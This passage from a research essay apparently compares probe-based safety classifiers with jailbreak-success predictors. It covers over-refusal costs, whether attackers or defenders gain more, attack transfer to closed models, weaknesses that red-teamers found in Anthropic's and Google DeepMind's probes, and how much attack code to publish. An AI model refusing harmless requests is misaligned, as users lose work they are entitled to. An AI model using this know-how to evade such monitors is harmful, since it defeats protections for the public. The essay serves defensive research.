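Counting refusals also misses useless answers. Simko and colleagues found that RepBend lowered Llama 3 8B's score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 75.4% to 49.1%. On a test of truthful written answers, the score fell from 46.4% to 2.1%. The score on MMLU, where the model only has to choose an option, fell by 3.5 points. Simko and colleagues warn that their own models may also produce incoherent text if they misclassify a harmless input as harmful. Testers therefore need to read or grade complete answers as well as count refusals.

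How much over-refusal is acceptable depends on the mix of requests the model receives. Suppose it receives 1,000 attacks and 10,000 harmless requests that resemble attacks. At the rates measured on WildJailbreak, replacing the original model with the defender trained against the 14B attacker would prevent about 650 harmful replies and add about 1,040 wrongful refusals. If there were 100 attacks instead of 1,000, the replacement would prevent about 65 harmful replies and still add about 1,040 wrongful refusals.

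## Who gains more from a predictor, attackers or defenders?

A predictor is most useful to someone who can read a model's hidden states and act on its predictions. For a closed commercial model, that is the developer. If the weights are public, attackers can do nearly everything the developer can, but they often have easier ways to get harmful replies.

### What each party can do

| Party | Collect labels | Fit a predictor | Follow its gradient back to the input | Change the model |
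|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Yes, before and after release | Yes | Yes | Yes, for everyone who uses the hosted version |
| Outside auditor who can read hidden states | Yes, within an agreed number of queries | Yes | Only with the weights or the developer's help | No |
| User of open weights | Yes, in private | Yes | Yes | Yes, but only their own copy |
| User who sees only replies | Yes, but the provider can watch | Only from text or another model's hidden states | Only on another model | No |

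The gain for auditors is the hardest to judge. A probe's gradient shows how a hidden state would have to change to raise the prediction, but working out how to change the input also requires the model's weights, unless the developer runs that calculation for the auditor. An auditor who can only read hidden states can still rank test inputs or run the kind of search that Jao and Lampinen use. Auditors can't fix what they find, so the value of their work depends on the developer's response.

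A user who sees only replies can measure success rates but can't connect them to the target's hidden states. Labelling 500 inputs with 20 replies each also takes 10,000 requests for harmful content, and the provider can notice and close the account long before then. Anthropic studied 832 accounts it had banned for cyber-related violations between March 2025 and March 2026, then expanded its "probe detections" to cover warning signs it found.

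### The argument that attackers gain more

The argument that attackers gain more has three premises. An attacker needs only one input that works, while a defender has to stop every such input. Nobody can recall a model's weights once people have downloaded them. And an attacker can develop an input on an open model, then use it against a closed one.

The first premise holds when a single reply is enough to cause harm, but some harmful projects need many correct answers. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) asked testers to find one jailbreak strategy that would get answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A reply counted only if it met at least half as many grading criteria as a reply from an unprotected model.

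Disguising a request can also make the answer worse. Cunningham and colleagues tested two attacks that lowered Claude Opus 4's accuracy on a difficult science exam from 74.2% to 32.3% in one case and 49% in the other. An attacker without expert knowledge may not be able to tell which answers are wrong.

The second premise is true, since people can keep using the old version of an open model after its developer publishes a hardened one. But they don't need a predictor to get harmful replies from it. Goel and colleagues found that ordinary fine-tuning on a few hundred harmful examples is enough. A predictor is therefore mainly useful to attackers for finding inputs that also work on models they can't change.

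The evidence for such transfer is mixed. The guided pictures that Xu and colleagues made on MiniGPT-4 raised attack success by 28 percentage points on that model and by 3 to 20 points on four other open models. When they also reworded the requests, success on GPT-4o rose from 26% to 70%. They don't report the effect of rewording alone, so it is unclear how much the predictor contributed. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and the result may not hold for newer systems with separate filters.

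### The argument that developers gain more

Developers have access to a model before anyone else, hold private data about how people use it, can retrain it, and can run a predictor on every request.

Early access to a model helps its developer if the predictor is ready in time. Jao and Lampinen's method makes this possible by training the predictor on a weaker model's conversations. If the developer then publishes the weights, this advantage ends at release, although any weaknesses fixed by then stay fixed in the published version.

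Having more private data isn't always an advantage. Cunningham and colleagues trained their probe on about a quarter of their examples and found that using more didn't help. The kind of data can matter a great deal. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes on short prompts and tested them on very long ones. A linear probe that averaged over all tokens missed 99% of the attacks in long prompts, while a probe that used the highest-scoring short passage missed only 3%. Training another type of probe on long prompts also worked well, but made training 22 times as expensive. Developers benefit from knowing what kinds of input their users send, because they can then test for failures like this one.

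A developer can retrain in response to each new attack, and the attacker then has to find another. But after retraining, a success predictor needs new replies and verdicts. A harm classifier is easier to maintain because its labels describe the text, so they remain valid. The developer only has to recompute the hidden states and refit the probe.

### Are hidden-state signals out of an attacker's reach?

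*Safety Beyond the Interface* (Khatri, Prabhu and Neogi, 2026) argues that probes give defenders an advantage because the signal is "structurally inaccessible to a black-box adversary". An external filter works from text that the attacker can also see, whereas a probe uses hidden states that the attacker can't observe.

This is true of reading the signal, but an attacker only needs to change it. Every new wording changes the hidden states, and the provider's response shows whether the input got through. An attacker can learn from those responses without seeing the hidden states, though much more slowly than by following a gradient.

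The experiments by Khatri and colleagues don't test the claim. They used Llama-3.1-8B, whose weights anyone can download, so an attacker could train a similar probe on the same hidden states. Their probe reached an F1 of 99% on the plainly worded prompts in WildJailbreak, but they left out the adversarial ones and leave resistance to attack for future work.

An attacker's access to the signal depends on how secret the weights are and how closely another model can substitute for the target. *Targeting Alignment* (Noirot Ferrand, Beugin and colleagues, 2025) shows that a classifier built from part of a model's own weights can imitate its refusal decisions well enough for attacks on the classifier to work on the full model. An attacker without those weights must use a different model, whose hidden states may encode the same request differently. The attack can still transfer if the input affects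 both models similarly, as some of Xu and colleagues' results suggest.

Keeping the weights secret makes attacks harder but doesn't prevent them. Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours attacking the probe-based system that Cunningham and colleagues built for Claude, and found one serious weakness, which took 30 hours to discover. An earlier version used two text classifiers and no probe. None of the paid testers found a jailbreak that made it answer all eight questions in similar detail to an unprotected model, but experts outside that programme did, with substantial effort and automated tools.

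### What developers report about production use

Anthropic and Google DeepMind have both published details of probes that screen requests for their commercial models, but these probes detect harmful content rather than predict whether an attack will succeed.

Anthropic's probe reads every layer of Claude and updates its score as the model writes. It costs very little to run. For a model with 46 layers and 4,096 numbers in each hidden state, a linear probe needs one multiplication and one addition per number:

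2 × 46 × 4,096 ≈ 377,000 operations per token

A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion operations per token, or roughly 21,000 times as many.

The training labels cover whole conversations, but the probe has to score every token. A harmful conversation may begin harmlessly, and the probe shouldn't learn to flag its opening. Cunningham and colleagues therefore average the scores of 16 consecutive tokens and weight each average z in the loss in proportion to e^z, so an average of 3 counts about 150 times as much as an average of −2. This loss barely penalises a low score on the harmless opening, but it heavily penalises a confident false alarm in a harmless conversation.

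When the probe's score exceeds a threshold, the conversation goes to a second classifier, a fine-tuned version of Claude Haiku 4.5 that reads the text. The system then combines the two:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × text classifier score

In tests on about 7,000 stored attack attempts, the probe and a text classifier agreed with each other less than two text classifiers did. This helps explain why combining the probe with a text classifier worked better than using either alone.

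Cunningham and colleagues ran the system on real Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026. This was a shadow deployment, which normally means that the system scores requests without affecting the replies. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the second classifier, and the whole system flagged 0.05% of traffic for refusal. Some of the flagged requests may have been real attacks, so false alarms made up at most 0.05% of traffic.

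The table compares this system with three designs that don't use probes. An attack counts as a serious weakness if it got detailed enough answers to more than five of the eight questions.

| System | Extra computation, relative to the earlier design | Serious weaknesses found | Share of production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier design, separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 13 in 695,000 queries | 0.073% |
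| One classifier that reads prompt and reply together | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two text classifiers in sequence | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then text classifier | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The clearest improvement is in cost. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), which introduced the earlier design, reports that the design added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. If the new system adds 3.5% as much, the increase is about 0.8%, which is consistent with Anthropic's figure of roughly 1%.

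Cunningham and colleagues compare their new system's 0.05% refusal rate with the 0.38% reported in 2025, which makes the fall in refusals look larger than it is. The 2025 figure represents about 19 extra refusals in a sample of 5,000 conversations. Their own version of the earlier design had a refusal rate of 0.073%, and the two intermediate designs had lower rates than the new system.

The evidence for better protection is also uncertain because serious weaknesses were rare. At the earlier design's rate, testers would find an average of 3.7 in 198,000 queries, but they would find one or none by chance about 12% of the time. The systems also protected different Claude models, and the payment rules and some questions changed between tests.

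Google DeepMind's probes detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Kramár and colleagues tested them on Gemini 2.5 Flash and report that the results informed the probes now running in Gemini products. These probes read only the prompt. The table compares the probe they selected with Gemini 2.5 Flash used as a text classifier.

| Test prompts | Type of error | Probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
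| Ordinary coding prompts | False alarm | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Very long ordinary prompts | False alarm | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| Harmless security questions | False alarm | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Short attacks | Missed | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Very long attacks | Missed | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Attacks spread over several turns | Missed | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Known jailbreaks | Missed | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| Attacks rewritten by another model | Missed | 42.5% | 20.7% |

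The probe costs less than one ten-thousandth as much as the language model and does better on about half of these tests. Using Flash only when the probe is uncertain gave a lower overall error than using Flash alone, at about one fiftieth of the cost, although the error bars are wide. These rates come from test sets, so they aren't directly comparable with Anthropic's rate on live traffic. A false-alarm rate of 0.7% would mean 7,000 false alarms in every million ordinary coding prompts, which is a good reason to have a second classifier check the probe's decisions.

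The last row of the table is the most worrying for defenders because the probe missed more than two fifths of a set of successful attacks. Kramár and colleagues had used an automatic check to confirm that these rewritten attacks got harmful replies. The result fits the finding by Luo and colleagues that a harm score can be weakest on the attacks that work, although the unfamiliar wording could be enough to explain the misses. Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that their methods don't significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks. Anthropic gave a similar warning about its own low-compute classifiers in 2025, advising developers to test against adaptive attackers before relying on good results from a fixed test set.

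False-alarm rates also depend on how cautious the developer wants to be. Anthropic set the classifiers for Claude Fable 5, a 2026 model, to block a wider range of borderline requests than before, and accepted more false alarms. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* links this caution to the model's hacking abilities. The 0.05% measured on Claude Sonnet 4.5 may therefore underestimate the rate for newer models.

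### What should researchers release?

Xu and colleagues plan to share their attack code only with verified researchers, while Jao and Lampinen have published theirs for anyone to use. What the code does partly justifies this difference. Xu and colleagues' code produces inputs designed to get harmful replies, and some of these inputs work on other models. Jao and Lampinen's code helps testers find many kinds of bad behaviour through conversation. It needs the target's hidden states, so customers of closed models can't use it directly, but someone with an open model could use it to pursue a harmful goal.

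When a paper already explains the method, restricting the code mainly stops people who lack the skill or time to rebuild it. The computing required isn't much of a barrier for a small model. Xu and colleagues needed about four hours on eight A100 chips to generate the replies for their training labels.

Restricting access to the code also makes the results harder to check. With the code, other researchers could probably work out details that Xu and colleagues leave out, such as whether they made new pictures to attack the fine-tuned model. Verified access still allows some of this checking, provided that some of the researchers who apply have no stake in the result.

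The decision whether to publish should be different for a method, a trained predictor and the inputs found by a search. A method works on future models and helps both attackers and defenders. Developers can use it before releasing a model, and outside researchers need it to reproduce the work, so there is usually a good case for publishing it. The case is weaker if the method is mainly useful for producing inputs that transfer to closed models, because attackers can then benefit without access to the target.

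A predictor works only with the model it was fitted to. For a closed model, publishing the predictor's weights gives ordinary users little direct help because they can't supply the hidden states it needs. If the predictor filters inputs to an open model, publishing it lets an attacker test inputs in private and use the gradient to adjust them until one gets through. Keeping the predictor secret offers some protection, but an attacker with the model's weights could train a substitute. A published predictor also becomes less useful to both sides once the developer retrains the model.

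Discovered inputs carry the most immediate risk because people can use them without understanding the search. A developer can try to block them on a hosted model, but they will keep working on copies of an open model that people have already downloaded. Researchers can reduce the risk by giving the inputs to affected developers first and publishing only the success rates, the judge's instructions and the code that calculates the results. Other researchers still need to see some of the inputs and replies, since judge errors can account for much of a reported success rate. Verified access is most useful here because it lets them check the replies without making the working attacks public.
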